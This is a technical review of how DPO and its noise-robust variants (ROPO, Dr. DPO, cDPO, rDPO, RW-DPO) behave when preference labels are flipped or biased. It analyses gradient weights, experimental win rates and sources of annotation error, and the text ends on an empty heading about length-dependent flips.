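*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO's weighting is risky with noisy labels. DPO gives a pair more weight when the implicit reward strongly contradicts its label, even though the label may be wrong.

The balance equation shows that Liang and colleagues' criticism applies mainly to later training. With clean labels the average pull on a shared margin would be σ(−M), and random flips reduce it to σ(−M) − ε. *PORT* (2026) uses the term gradient bias for the difference between the gradients on noisy and clean data. In this simple case the bias stays at −ε throughout training, while the clean pull shrinks. With ε = 0.2, flips cancel 40% of the clean pull at a margin of 0, 74% at a margin of 1, and more than all of it at a margin of 2.

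They also prove that a DPO model fitted to unlimited noisy data reproduces the weakened preferences in the recorded labels. They therefore conclude that DPO is not noise-tolerant, although the preferred response stays the same.

A second complaint is that DPO's loss reliably separates clean from flipped pairs only if the model is already close to its final predictions. This limits the option of training for a while and then discarding the pairs with the highest loss as likely bad labels. Liang and colleagues calculate that, when the flip rate is 30% and true preferences split 60 to 40, the predicted probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values for the loss to separate them reliably.

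Their remedy mixes the DPO loss with α times a second term, σ(−m), which flattens when the margin m is very negative. At their usual setting of α = 14, a flipped pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.59 and a clean pair with a margin of +2 has a weight of 0.40, so the ratio of flipped to clean weight falls from 7.4 to about 1.5. With 20% flips, the balance point rises from 1.39 to about 3.8.

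The added term is an example of a symmetric loss, for which f(m) + f(−m) equals a constant K. Nishimori and colleagues use such losses on their own. The average noisy loss is then

(1 − ε)f(M) + εf(−M) = (1 − 2ε)f(M) + εK

and its minimum is in the same place as without noise. A clean pair at +M and a flipped pair at −M always have equal weight, so the majority wins at every stage. In the digit experiment with 40% flips, the sigmoid loss σ(−m) kept 68.8% accuracy, about ten points above the logistic loss. That is much better but still well below its 91.2% on clean labels, because a loss that tolerates noise on average can still fit errors in a finite dataset.

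Symmetric losses also discard information about how strong a preference is. Under the sigmoid loss, the best prediction is 100% for any response that more than half of people prefer. A 51-to-49 preference therefore gets the same prediction as a unanimous one, which brings back the overconfidence that IPO was designed to prevent. Liang and colleagues keep a small share of the DPO loss partly because less confident predictions could help avoid discrimination against minorities.

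### The case that DPO is already robust

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) take a more favourable view of DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. They argue that DPO resists pointwise noise, meaning low-quality responses such as incoherent text, but not pairwise noise, meaning swapped labels.

Their argument uses distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model on the least favourable data distribution within a distance η of the observed one. Wu and colleagues rewrite the RLHF goal as maximising the reward while keeping KL(π, π_ref) at or below η. The solution has the same form as DPO's implicit reward, with β as the multiplier that enforces the limit. Its best value is

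β* = √(variance of the reward under π_ref / 2η)

If poor SFT data produce a poor reference model, training needs to search further away from it. This means a larger η and a smaller β, with β halving when η quadruples. The results of their experiments are consistent with this. When all the added film-review data were of low quality, a GPT-2 model trained with β = 0.01 did better than one with β = 0.1. On dialogue data, the best β fell as they added more rejected responses to the SFT stage.

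"Robust" is a generous word for this. A robust method prepares for the worst case, whereas the rewritten goal has the model look for the highest reward it can find near the reference. In the dialogue experiment the preference pairs also stayed the same, so it tested recovery from a bad starting point and not tolerance of bad labels. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the pairs instead, a smaller β did not restore performance. (Raising β has not helped in other experiments either.)

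For swapped labels they therefore propose Dr. DPO, which minimises

−β′ log(average of σ(m)^(1/β′))

Dr. DPO multiplies each pair's DPO weight by σ(m)^(1/β′), divided by the average of that quantity over the data. The paper gives an example with a clean pair that the model ranks correctly with probability 0.90 and a flipped pair whose label the model gives a probability of 0.37. With β′ = 0.1, the multipliers are about 2 for the clean pair and 0 for the flipped one. At the default of β′ = 1, they are 1.42 and 0.58, and the flipped pair still has 2.7 times the weight of the clean one, compared with 6.6 times under DPO.

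The formula favours the pairs that the model already fits best, which is the reverse of the worst-case optimisation that Wu and colleagues describe. This works if the model is mostly right, but if it has learned a mistaken preference, the method will discount the labels that could correct it.

At its default setting of β′ = 1, Dr. DPO minimises −log of the average σ(m). Over a full dataset, this has the same optimum as the sigmoid loss, the average of σ(−m). Dr. DPO at this setting, the extra term in ROPO and one of Nishimori and colleagues' losses therefore share an optimum, although they were derived differently.

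*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne, 2025) sets a stricter standard, requiring the influence of a flipped pair to vanish as the clean model becomes more certain that the label is wrong. DPO fails because its weight approaches 1, and IPO does worse because its influence is unbounded. The paper also lists Dr. DPO as a failure, which is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' gradient, where the factor σ(m)^(1/β′) goes to zero. Fujisawa and colleagues' own method, Hölder-DPO, multiplies the influence of a flipped pair by σ(m)^γ, a factor of the same form. To estimate how many labels are wrong, they also assume that a correct model would give flipped labels almost no probability, which is false when the two responses are nearly equally good.

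Much of the dispute depends on what a method should still learn correctly when labels are noisy. Tang and colleagues note that a convex loss must slope downwards at zero, a condition linked to recovering the response that most labels favour. The logistic loss meets this condition, and random flips at a rate below one half don't change which response most labels favour. Nishimori and colleagues prove that correct rankings are enough for the trained model to earn a higher average true reward than the reference model. With unlimited data, plain DPO still ranks responses correctly under such noise, but it doesn't preserve the strength of preferences, and individual wrong labels still affect training.

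### Label smoothing and the rDPO correction

Two other methods use an estimate of the flip rate. Write L(m) for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and L(−m) for the loss if its label were reversed. Conservative DPO (cDPO), a form of label smoothing that Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, minimises

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

Label smoothing treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that this lowers every DPO weight by ε, to σ(−m) − ε. Flipping a share ε of clean labels has the same effect on average, so smoothing data that already contain flips weakens the preference a second time. With 20% flips and 20% smoothing, the model's probability for a unanimous preference settles at 68%, compared with 80% from flips alone, and the cap on the margin drops from 1.39 to 0.75. However, smoothing also stops an individual flipped pair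 from reaching a large margin in the wrong direction.

Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, describe smoothing as a trade-off between bias and variance. With no smoothing, the gradient is right on average but varies with each random label. With 50% smoothing, the label has no effect, so it adds no variance but the model learns nothing from it. For squared error, they find that the best amount of smoothing is 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that people prefer the first response. This is 50% when preferences are evenly split and 0 when they are unanimous. Since p is unknown, they estimate it from how often the model's predictions match the labels at each level of confidence.

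Chowdhury and colleagues' own method, rDPO, subtracts the reversed loss instead of adding it:

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

For ε = 0.2, the coefficients are 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and −0.2/0.6 = −1/3. Let m be the margin in the correct direction. A correct label, which occurs 80% of the time, contributes (4/3)L(m) − (1/3)L(−m), and a flipped one contributes (4/3)L(−m) − (1/3)L(m). On average, the coefficient of L(m) is

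0.8 × 4/3 − 0.2 × 1/3 = 1

and that of L(−m) is

−0.8 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 4/3 = 0

Averaged over correct and flipped labels, the corrected loss equals the clean loss. At m = 2, for example, the corrected loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one, and their weighted average is 0.127, which equals L(2).

The next table compares the weights for ε = 0.2. It leaves out the averaging factor in Dr. DPO, which is the same for every pair.

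| Method | Weight | Flipped pair at −2 | Clean pair at +2 | Cap with 20% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | σ(−m) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| cDPO | σ(−m) − ε | 0.68 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| rDPO | σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε) | 1.21 | 0.45 | none |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | σ(m)σ(−m) | 0.10 | 0.10 | none |
| ROPO, α = 14 | DPO weight plus sigmoid term, rescaled | 0.59 | 0.40 | 3.8 |

rDPO gives flipped pairs even more weight than DPO does. It works on average because correct pairs gain the same amount and outnumber them. But for a single recorded pair its loss has no minimum, since the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. A network able to fit each pair separately would have an incentive to push flipped pairs towards infinite margins in the wrong direction. Chowdhury and colleagues rule this out in their proofs by assuming that the network's outputs are bounded.

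### The price in data, and what the proofs assume

The error bound for rDPO is of order

(1/(1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where n is the number of pairs and d the number of parameters. To keep the bound constant as ε rises, n has to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in the counting argument. That is 1.6 times as many pairs at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.25 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%. Put differently, 10,000 pairs with 20% flips are worth about 3,600 clean ones.

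The bound applies to rDPO and does not show that plain DPO does worse on the same noisy data. Experiments comparing the two have had mixed results. With 40% of labels flipped on the film-review task, Chowdhury and colleagues' rDPO model reached a mean reward of 0.99 and their DPO model 0.88. Nishimori and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for one epoch, giving rDPO the exact flip rate, and found almost no difference. With 40% of labels flipped in Anthropic's dialogue data, the win rates were 79.7% for rDPO and 79.6% for DPO. Such a small difference is plausible if training ended before the margins reached the cap, because up to that point both losses push in the same direction.

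The theory also assumes a known flip rate. In the earlier example, 20% flips reduced an 80% preference to a recorded 68%. With ε set to 0.2, rDPO recovers the 80%. Setting it to 0.1 gives 72.5%, and setting it to 0.3 gives 95%. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. Newer methods, such as *RE-PO* and *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), instead estimate the reliability of each label during training. The latter gives a trusted pair its usual DPO weight and a fully doubtful one a weight of zero. Its analysis also shows that reversing every label and every reliability estimate fits the data equally well, so the method needs a penalty on distrusting labels to choose between the two solutions.

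The bound on the trained model's reward requires a log-linear policy, in which the log-probabilities are linear in fixed features of the prompt and response, apart from a normalising constant. This roughly describes training only the last layer of a network. For full neural networks, the bound on the parameter error has an extra term that does not shrink with more data. The main term is also uninformative at realistic sizes, since √(d/n) is 100 with a billion parameters and 100,000 pairs. The analysis also requires good coverage, meaning that the SFT model's responses vary along every feature. If that model never refuses a request, for instance, its response pairs contain no information about whether people would prefer a refusal.

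Finally, the flips must be independent of content. In the earlier example, annotators mislabelled 60% of the pairs where the shorter answer was better, but only 6% of all pairs. Setting ε to 6% would move the estimated support for the shorter answers from 40% to 39%, slightly further from the truth.

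## Experiments that flip preference labels at random

Researchers can test these theories directly by reversing a known share of the labels in a preference dataset, retraining the model and measuring how much worse it gets. Gao and colleagues ran the first systematic study of this kind on language models.

### Flip rates from 5% to 50%

The researchers used T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter model, on two tasks: summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. For each task they trained an 11-billion-parameter reward model on human preferences and treated its scores as the truth. The SFT model wrote eight responses to every prompt, which they grouped at random into four pairs. The 93,000 training entries for summarisation therefore gave up to about 370,000 pairs. The reward model labelled the pairs, a simulated annotator corrupted some of the labels, and the researchers trained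 the model on the result using DPO with β = 0.5. They then used the reward model to compare the trained model's responses with the SFT model's on new prompts. They repeated each experiment 5 to 10 times.

More noise always lowered the win rate, but the size of the drop depended on how much noise there already was. Below a flip rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the SFT model more than half the time on both tasks. At 50%, where the labels contain no information, it lost more often than it won.

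The paper's abstract reports the 30-point drop without mentioning that it occurs only when label noise exceeds 40%. Raising the noise from 10% to 20% caused a drop of less than ten points, but someone who read only the abstract might expect a much larger one.

Im and Li's persona experiments also show a slow decline followed by a steep one. Their theory, in which random labels leave margin accuracy at exactly one half, does not by itself explain the result at 50%. Random labels still change the model, and most changes unrelated to quality probably make its text worse.

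The decline may be slow at first partly because the win rate can't rise above 100%. Suppose the difference in quality between the trained model's response and the SFT model's is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 standard deviations when the labels are clean. Suppose also that this mean shrinks in proportion to 1 − 2ε, so every ten points of noise lower it by the same amount. The win rate would then be 98% with no flips, 95% at a flip rate of 10%, 88% at 20%, 79% at 30%, 66% at 40% and 50% at 50%. The first ten points of noise would lower the win rate by 3 points and the last ten by 16, although the loss of quality is the same. Gao and colleagues saw an even steeper final drop, so this effect can't explain the whole curve. Still, a flat win rate at low noise doesn't prove that the model's quality was unaffected.

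### The source of the noise made little difference

Gao and colleagues compared three simulated annotators. One flipped labels at random, another was uncertain about pairs with similar true scores, with a larger γ increasing the uncertainty, and the third misread the scores. They adjusted each annotator until it mislabelled the intended share of a sample of 1,000 pairs.

At equal error rates, the three did similar harm. This is a little surprising, since errors on close pairs ought to matter less. At high rates, it happens because an annotator who is wrong 40% of the time must be unsure about nearly everything. Reaching that rate for summarisation took γ = 3.9, at which 44% of pairs with a gap of 1 get the wrong label, as do 26% of pairs with a gap of 4. At an error rate of 20%, the two kinds of noise differ clearly. With γ = 0.9, the wrong label goes to 25% of pairs with a gap of 1 but only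 1% of pairs with a gap of 4, so the errors fall almost entirely on close pairs, yet the win rates did not differ significantly.

*PORT* (November 2026) includes a similar comparison at a 40% flip rate on Anthropic's dialogue data. Plain DPO had a win rate of 53.4% with random flips and 53.5% with errors concentrated on close pairs.

### Regularisation failed, and filtering helped in some cases

Gao and colleagues then tried two standard ways to reduce overfitting. Raising β, which strengthens the KL penalty, did not reduce the harm from noise, and for summarisation it sometimes made the model worse. This makes sense, because a stronger penalty limits correct and incorrect changes alike. Increasing dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, hurt performance considerably.

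Filtering worked better. Gao and colleagues calculated σ(gap) for each pair, where the gap is the better response's score minus the other's, and discarded pairs below a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 keeps only pairs whose scores differ by more than 1.39. This removed over half of the data but improved the win rate at every noise level when the errors came from close cases or misread scores. With γ = 0.9, a pair that passes this filter has at most an 18% chance of a wrong label, compared with 50% for an exact tie. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data, and performance suffered.

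The filter did not help against random flips, because they affect clear and close pairs equally often, so filtering leaves the share of wrong labels unchanged. The cases where it worked were also easier than those a developer would face, because Gao and colleagues computed the gaps with the same reward model that defined the correct labels. A developer with such a model could use it to relabel the data instead.

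### Plain DPO in newer experiments

Most later experiments come from papers that propose a noise-resistant alternative to DPO and include plain DPO as a baseline. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (October 2026), which introduces RW-DPO, shows most clearly how plain DPO gets worse as more labels are flipped. Its experiments fine-tune Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, for two epochs on 19,852 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences based on AI ratings. The Skywork reward model judged responses to 2,000 prompts, and each result is an average over three random seeds. In comparisons with a DPO model trained on the unflipped labels, where equal quality would give a 50% win rate, plain DPO won 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped, 41.7% with 20% and 34.5% with 30%.

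Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, also flipped labels at random, but they used plain DPO only as the comparison model and did not publish how much it declined. We can estimate this from their results for Qwen2.5-7B on two other datasets, Nectar and ORPO-mix. On unflipped labels, their method and DPO were about equal, with their method winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons. When both trained on the same flipped labels, their method won 56.5% and 60.5% at a flip rate of 20%, and 72.3% and 69.5% at 30%. If the flips did not make their method worse, plain DPO would win only about 40 to 44% of comparisons against its clean-label version at 20% flips, and 28 to 31% at 30%. If their method did get worse, DPO declined further than these estimates.

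*PORT* tests plain DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data by comparing the trained model with the one it started from. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model in 59.3% of decided comparisons at a flip rate of 20%, 56.8% at 30% and 53.4% at 40%. Over the same range, the share of responses that a safety classifier accepted fell from 45% to 38%. There was no run without flips, so we don't know how much performance fell between flip rates of 0% and 20%.

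| Source | Model and training data | Flip rate | Comparison model and judge | Plain DPO's win rate | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | T5-Large; summaries and dialogue | 0 to 50% | SFT model; 11B reward model | above 50% up to 45% noise | under 10 points per ten points of noise below 30%; 20 to 30 above 40% |
| *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* | Qwen2.5-1.5B; UltraFeedback | 10, 20, 30% | DPO on unflipped labels; Skywork | 45.9, 41.7, 34.5% | 4, 8 and 16 points |
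| Cho and colleagues (inferred) | Qwen2.5-7B; Nectar, ORPO-mix | 20, 30% | DPO on unflipped labels; Skywork | about 40–44%, 28–31% | about 6–10 and 19–22 points |
| *PORT* | model unspecified; Anthropic harmlessness data | 20, 30, 40% | starting model; GPT-4 | 59.3, 56.8, 53.4% | 6 points from 20 to 40%; no clean run |
| *PORT* | Llama 2 7B; AlpacaFarm | 30% | starting model; GPT-4 | 56.8% | no clean run |
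| *PORT* | Qwen3-4B; AlpacaFarm | 30% | starting model; GPT-4 | 46.3% | no clean run |

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison model. A win rate against the SFT model starts high, so it can fall a long way and still show that training helped. If the comparison is with clean-label DPO, the win rate starts at 50%, where small changes in quality affect it most.

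The two scales can be roughly reconciled. With the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and the same judge, Cho and colleagues found that one-epoch DPO beat the SFT model in 78.4% of comparisons on UltraFeedback prompts. If win rates combine as the Bradley-Terry formula implies, the losses in the RW-DPO experiments would lower that 78% to 75% at a flip rate of 10%, 72% at 20% and 66% at 30%. No step would lower the win rate by more than seven points, so Gao and colleagues' rule of less than ten points per step would hold here too, even though the results look much worse in the table. The conversion is approximate because the two DPO models had different amounts of training and data.

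Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, used standard DPO as the comparison model, so their win rates can't show how much DPO itself declined. On Anthropic's dialogue data, their method beat DPO in 74% of comparisons when 30% of labels were flipped and in 41% when 40% were flipped. The lower win rate isn't evidence that DPO recovered, since ties rose from about 13% to 43% of comparisons, perhaps because both models had learned little.

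The experiments also differ in how many errors the "clean" data already contained. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a flip rate of 0% meant that every label agreed with the judge. UltraFeedback's original labels might not. Cho and colleagues found that a separate reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 unflipped labels. If all of these were errors, flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels would raise the total error rate from 23% to 28%, 34% or 39%, respectively. The experiments would then cover only the steeper part of the curve. The reward model may well be wrong about some of these pairs, but it belongs to the same Skywork series as the judge. Where the judge agrees with it, those labels count as errors in the evaluation even if they are correct.

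Judges can disagree about whether training on noisy labels helped. In *PORT*'s experiment with Qwen3-4B and 30% of labels flipped, plain DPO raised the average reward-model score by 2.18 from the starting point, a clear improvement by that measure. But GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's responses only 46.3% of the time, which suggests that training was slightly harmful.

Training settings differ as well. Cho and colleagues trained for one epoch and the main RW-DPO results come after two, which could matter because, in theory, flipped labels do more damage once margins have grown. Both papers set β to 0.01, and *PORT* used 0.1. Gao and colleagues used 0.5, which pulls the model much more strongly towards the reference model. They also trained on the SFT model's own responses, which were probably closer to its test-time output than the stored responses in UltraFeedback.

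Some of the variation in these results is chance. Cho and colleagues retrained plain DPO on clean UltraFeedback labels with three random seeds and compared the results with one fixed DPO run. On Vicuna, a benchmark with 80 prompts, the average win rate was 41.3%, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Changing the seed could therefore look as harmful as flipping 20% of the labels does in the RW-DPO experiments. On 2,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the average was 46.9%, with a standard deviation of 3.1 points. *PORT*'s dialogue results use 100 prompts and leave out ties and inconsistent judgements, so each win rate has a standard error of about five points or more. The six-point fall in *PORT*'s win rate between flip rates of 20% and 40% is in the expected direction, but it is weak evidence of how quickly the win rate falls as more labels are flipped.

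### Weak baselines

Researchers who propose a robust method have more reason to tune it carefully than to tune plain DPO. *PORT* describes a grid search over its own method's two parameters, while every DPO-based method used β = 0.1. The RW-DPO researchers chose one setting of their method from three candidates and used the shared recipe for DPO. Neither choice is unusual or improper, but the published gap between DPO and the robust methods probably overstates how much a developer would gain by switching from a well-tuned DPO run.

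The results for conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, show how much these comparisons vary between experiments. At a flip rate of 30%, it beat plain DPO by 61.8% to 56.8% in *PORT*'s dialogue experiment. In the RW-DPO experiments it did worse than plain DPO, 29.9% to 34.5%, even though it was given the true flip rate. In Qu and colleagues' summarisation test it won 11% of comparisons against DPO and lost about 36%. The poor results fit the earlier calculation that smoothing weakens preferences which the flips have already weakened, but that calculation also applies to *PORT*'s experiment, where conservative DPO did better.

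Studies of the same dataset also disagree on plain DPO. On Anthropic's dialogue data at a 40% flip rate, *PORT* reports a win rate of 53.4%, while Nishimori and colleagues found 79.6%. Since the flip rate was the same, the gap must come mainly from differences in models, prompts, comparison models and judges.

### Robust methods do not need to find most of the flips

In the RW-DPO experiments, two methods trained on flipped labels did better than DPO trained on the original labels, and they lost almost no performance as noise increased. RW-DPO's win rate against clean-label DPO was 53.4% with 10% of labels flipped, 53.7% with 20% and 55.1% with 30%. The corresponding win rates for PLC-DPO, Cho and colleagues' method, were 53.7%, 54.2% and 54.0%.

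These methods detect and correct flipped pairs rather badly, which casts doubt on the obvious explanation for their resistance to label noise. RW-DPO flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs along with 11 to 13% of the unflipped ones, and at most half of its flags were right. PLC-DPO mixes into each pair's loss some weight on the reversed label, but in the same experiments flipped pairs received no more of this weight than chance would give them. PLC-DPO separated the pairs better in Cho and colleagues' own tests. With 20% of labels flipped, it gave the reversed label an average weight of 0.47 on flipped pairs and 0.20 on the others.

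Both methods also beat DPO without any flipped labels, winning 52.8% and 53.8%, so some of their advantage must come from something other than undoing the added noise. They may be correcting errors that were already in UltraFeedback, or they may just stop margins from growing too large. The second explanation doesn't easily account for conservative DPO, which also limits margins but did worse than plain DPO in the same experiments. Either way, a flat curve for a robust method doesn't prove that the method can tell good labels from bad.

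### Reward models with a third of the labels wrong

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, studied label noise in training reward models rather than in DPO. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a 4-billion-parameter model, formed 300 pairs per prompt, and used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to define the true preferences. In the noisy condition, they drew each label at random using the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which made 33.6% of the 300,000 labels wrong. They then trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 pairs and used these models to select the best of up to 8,192 candidate responses to new prompts.

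Their theory puts a ceiling on how much true reward anyone can gain from M comparisons:

gain ≤ s · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here s is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting model, and p is the probability that a given response is a candidate answer to a given prompt. Label noise does not change the ceiling. Under the paper's assumptions, a suitable set of comparisons still achieves growth of the same square-root-of-logarithm form when labels are noisy, but the constant depends on the amount of noise.

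The experiments roughly followed this pattern. For the smallest reward model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a curve of the form a + b√(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best reward gain with clean labels and 95.1% with noisy ones. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the figures were 98.9% and 96.3%. More data therefore kept helping, at a roughly similar rate, when a third of the labels were wrong. These percentages don't measure how much the noise reduced the reward, because a model that lost half its gain could fit the formula equally well.

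The formula suggests why noise might do little harm when data are plentiful. If the wrong labels acted like random flips, the counting argument would make 300,000 pairs with 33.6% errors worth about 32,000 clean ones. That is a loss of about nine-tenths of the data, but √(log M) would fall by only 9%, from 3.55 to 3.22. The same proportional loss would matter more at small M.

Two features of the design also favour robustness. The wrong labels fell mostly on pairs with similar scores, so they did less harm than random flips would. Each training prompt also had 300 pairs, so a reward model could average out errors about that prompt over unusually many comparisons. Gao and colleagues had four pairs per prompt, and many preference datasets have one.

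### What random flips can and cannot show about real annotation

Flipping labels at random lets researchers set the exact error rate, which they cannot do with real annotation. The experiments can therefore show that wrong labels reduce performance, and that the reduction is modest at low flip rates on several models and datasets. They also support the averaging explanation over the idea that the model merely imitates its labels, since a model that reproduced every error would not improve at a flip rate of 45%.

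Gao and colleagues' curve is harder to apply to a real dataset, where a developer may know how often two annotators disagree but not how often they are wrong. If the annotators make random errors independently, each at a rate ε, they disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs, so 25% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 15%. If they share a mistaken belief, they could agree on every pair and still be wrong about many of them.

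Random flipping also produces many obvious mistakes, because it is as likely to reverse a pair with an excellent answer and a useless one as it is to reverse a close call. Real annotators presumably make obvious mistakes much less often. These mistakes should be easier for a robust method to detect. In *PORT*'s comparison of noise types, the paper's own method had a win rate of 65.9% with random flips but 62.5% when the errors fell on close pairs, and Dr. DPO dropped from 61.8% to 58.5%. Plain DPO, which has no step for identifying errors, scored the same in both cases. Robust methods may therefore look better in tests with random flips than they would on careful human labels.

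The most important limitation is that none of the artificial annotators had a consistent bias, the one kind of error that more data doesn't correct. Gao and colleagues found that the error rate matters more than the type of noise, but they tested only three types, and the finding can't be extended to annotators who all prefer the longer answer.

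## Errors in real preference data, and errors that are not random

Nobody knows the flip rate of a real preference dataset, so researchers estimate it by comparing the labels with each other or with a source they trust more. The estimates that Gao and colleagues compiled from earlier work range from 19% to about 41%, apart from one of 15%.

| Who or what supplied the labels | Dataset | Share counted as noise |
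|---|---|---|
| People | MT-Bench (chatbot test questions) | 19–37% |
| AI judges | MT-Bench | 15–34% |
| AI judges | Reddit summaries | 22% |
| AI judges | Chatbot Arena | 22–36% |
| AI judges | Anthropic dialogue data | about 28–30% |
| AI judges | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | about 41% |
| Reward models | Reddit summaries | 21–27% |
| Reward models | Stanford Human Preferences | 26% |
| Reward models | WebGPT (answers to questions) | 35% |
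| Reward models | Meta's helpfulness and safety data | 36–37% |

These percentages do not all measure the same thing. For a reward model, "noise" usually means the share of held-out human labels it fails to predict, and those labels contain errors too. If 20% of them were wrong, a perfect reward model would appear to be wrong 20% of the time.

In *Robust Preference Optimization with Provable Noise Tolerance for LLMs*, an early version of the ROPO paper, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) compared human annotators, two language models and the dataset's own labels on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Agreement ranged from 57 to 76%, which they read as roughly 25 to 45% noise. That reading assumes that one of the two sources being compared is always right. If both make independent errors at the same rate, 57% agreement corresponds to an error rate of 31%, and 76% to one of 14%. The human figures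 come from only 200 pairs, so each has a standard error of about three percentage points.

### Disagreement without mistakes

Both conversions assume that every pair has a right answer. But if 69% of people prefer one summary and 31% prefer the other, two people picked at random would agree 57% of the time, even if neither made a mistake. A split of 86 to 14 would produce 76% agreement. An agreement rate alone therefore can't show whether annotators are careless or have different tastes.

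*Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) reserves the word "error" for labels with an invalid cause, such as a misread instruction or a wrong click. It calls the rest human label variation; for example, one annotator may value brevity and another warmth. It cites a study of MultiPref and HelpSteer2 by Zhang and colleagues, in which annotators disagreed on over 30% of examples. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. At a disagreement rate of 30%, that would be less than 8% of all examples, far below the figures in the table.

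Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that 69% of people prefer should lose 31% of its comparisons, so a model that learns well from such labels is not overcoming 31% noise. Some of the apparent resistance to bad labels probably comes from counting ordinary differences of opinion as errors.

Most public datasets don't show the distinction because they keep only one label per pair, from either a single annotator or a vote. HelpSteer2 at first published only its annotators' average scores but later added the individual scores, which let developers at least distinguish pairs that split annotators evenly from pairs on which they all agreed.

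### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Another way to separate taste from error is to ask the same person twice, since a stable taste should produce the same answer. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, matched similarly worded items that the same person had rated in PRISM, where people score chatbot responses, or in PluriHarms, where they score how harmful a prompt is. They counted a gap of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By this measure, 20% of 683 matched pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, and 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

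In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and response were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as "non-attitudes", meaning that the annotator probably had no preference to report. For example, one person rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed another 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. One annotator rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it first looked balanced and then evasive. Four cases looked like misreadings, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view. The classification depends on the researchers' judgement and covers only ratings already found to be inconsistent, so it does not show how common non-attitudes are in the whole dataset.

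Random inconsistency would average out if it were centred on the right answer. In PluriHarms, however, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower, on average, than the other half. Some of this link between consistency and ratings may come from the scale, because a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. It isn't clear that the new verdicts are better, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

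Pairwise labels should be less affected by changes in how generous an annotator is overall. An annotator in a generous mood may score both responses ten points higher, which leaves the comparison unchanged. But a mood that favours one kind of response over another would still affect the label.

### A shared bias gets firmer with more data

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter answer, and the longer one is better in exactly half of them. Labelling errors then reverse 30% of all labels, always in favour of the longer answer. All 300 reversals fall on the 500 pairs where the shorter answer is better, so the longer answer is labelled better in 800 pairs, even though length is unrelated to quality.

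A reward model whose only input is length should learn a reward gap of 0. From these labels it would learn a gap of ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in favour of the longer answer. The standard error of that estimate is 0.25 with 100 pairs and 0.025 with 10,000, so more data reduces the uncertainty around the wrong value.

A more capable reward model that could recognise the pairs in which the shorter answer is better would still have this problem, because 60% of the labels in that group are wrong. The table compares these errors with random flips at the same overall rate of 30%, and gives each expected lead in standard deviations (SD).

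| Pairs in dataset | Pairs where the shorter answer is better | Biased flips: lead of wrong labels | Random flips: lead of correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 10 (1.4 SD) | 20 (3.1 SD) |
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 (4.6 SD) | 200 (9.8 SD) |
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 (14 SD) | 2,000 (31 SD) |

Random flips have to reach 50% before they destroy the majority, but here biased flips need only 25%.

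Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show how working conditions could produce such a shift. In their model, the probability of preferring a response depends on the annotator's state, and the reward model learns the average over the states in the data. Suppose rested annotators choose a frank answer over a soothing one 60% of the time, and exhausted annotators choose it 30% of the time. Once exhausted annotators supply more than a third of the labels, most labels favour the soothing answer.

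This can happen even if the annotators don't influence each other. If shared conditions also make their errors correlated, a large dataset contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. With a correlation of just 0.01 between any two labels, 1,000 labels provide about as much information as 91 independent ones. It is unknown how often working conditions shift labels this way, because most public evidence about strain among such workers concerns content moderation, not preference ranking.

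### Length-dependent flips

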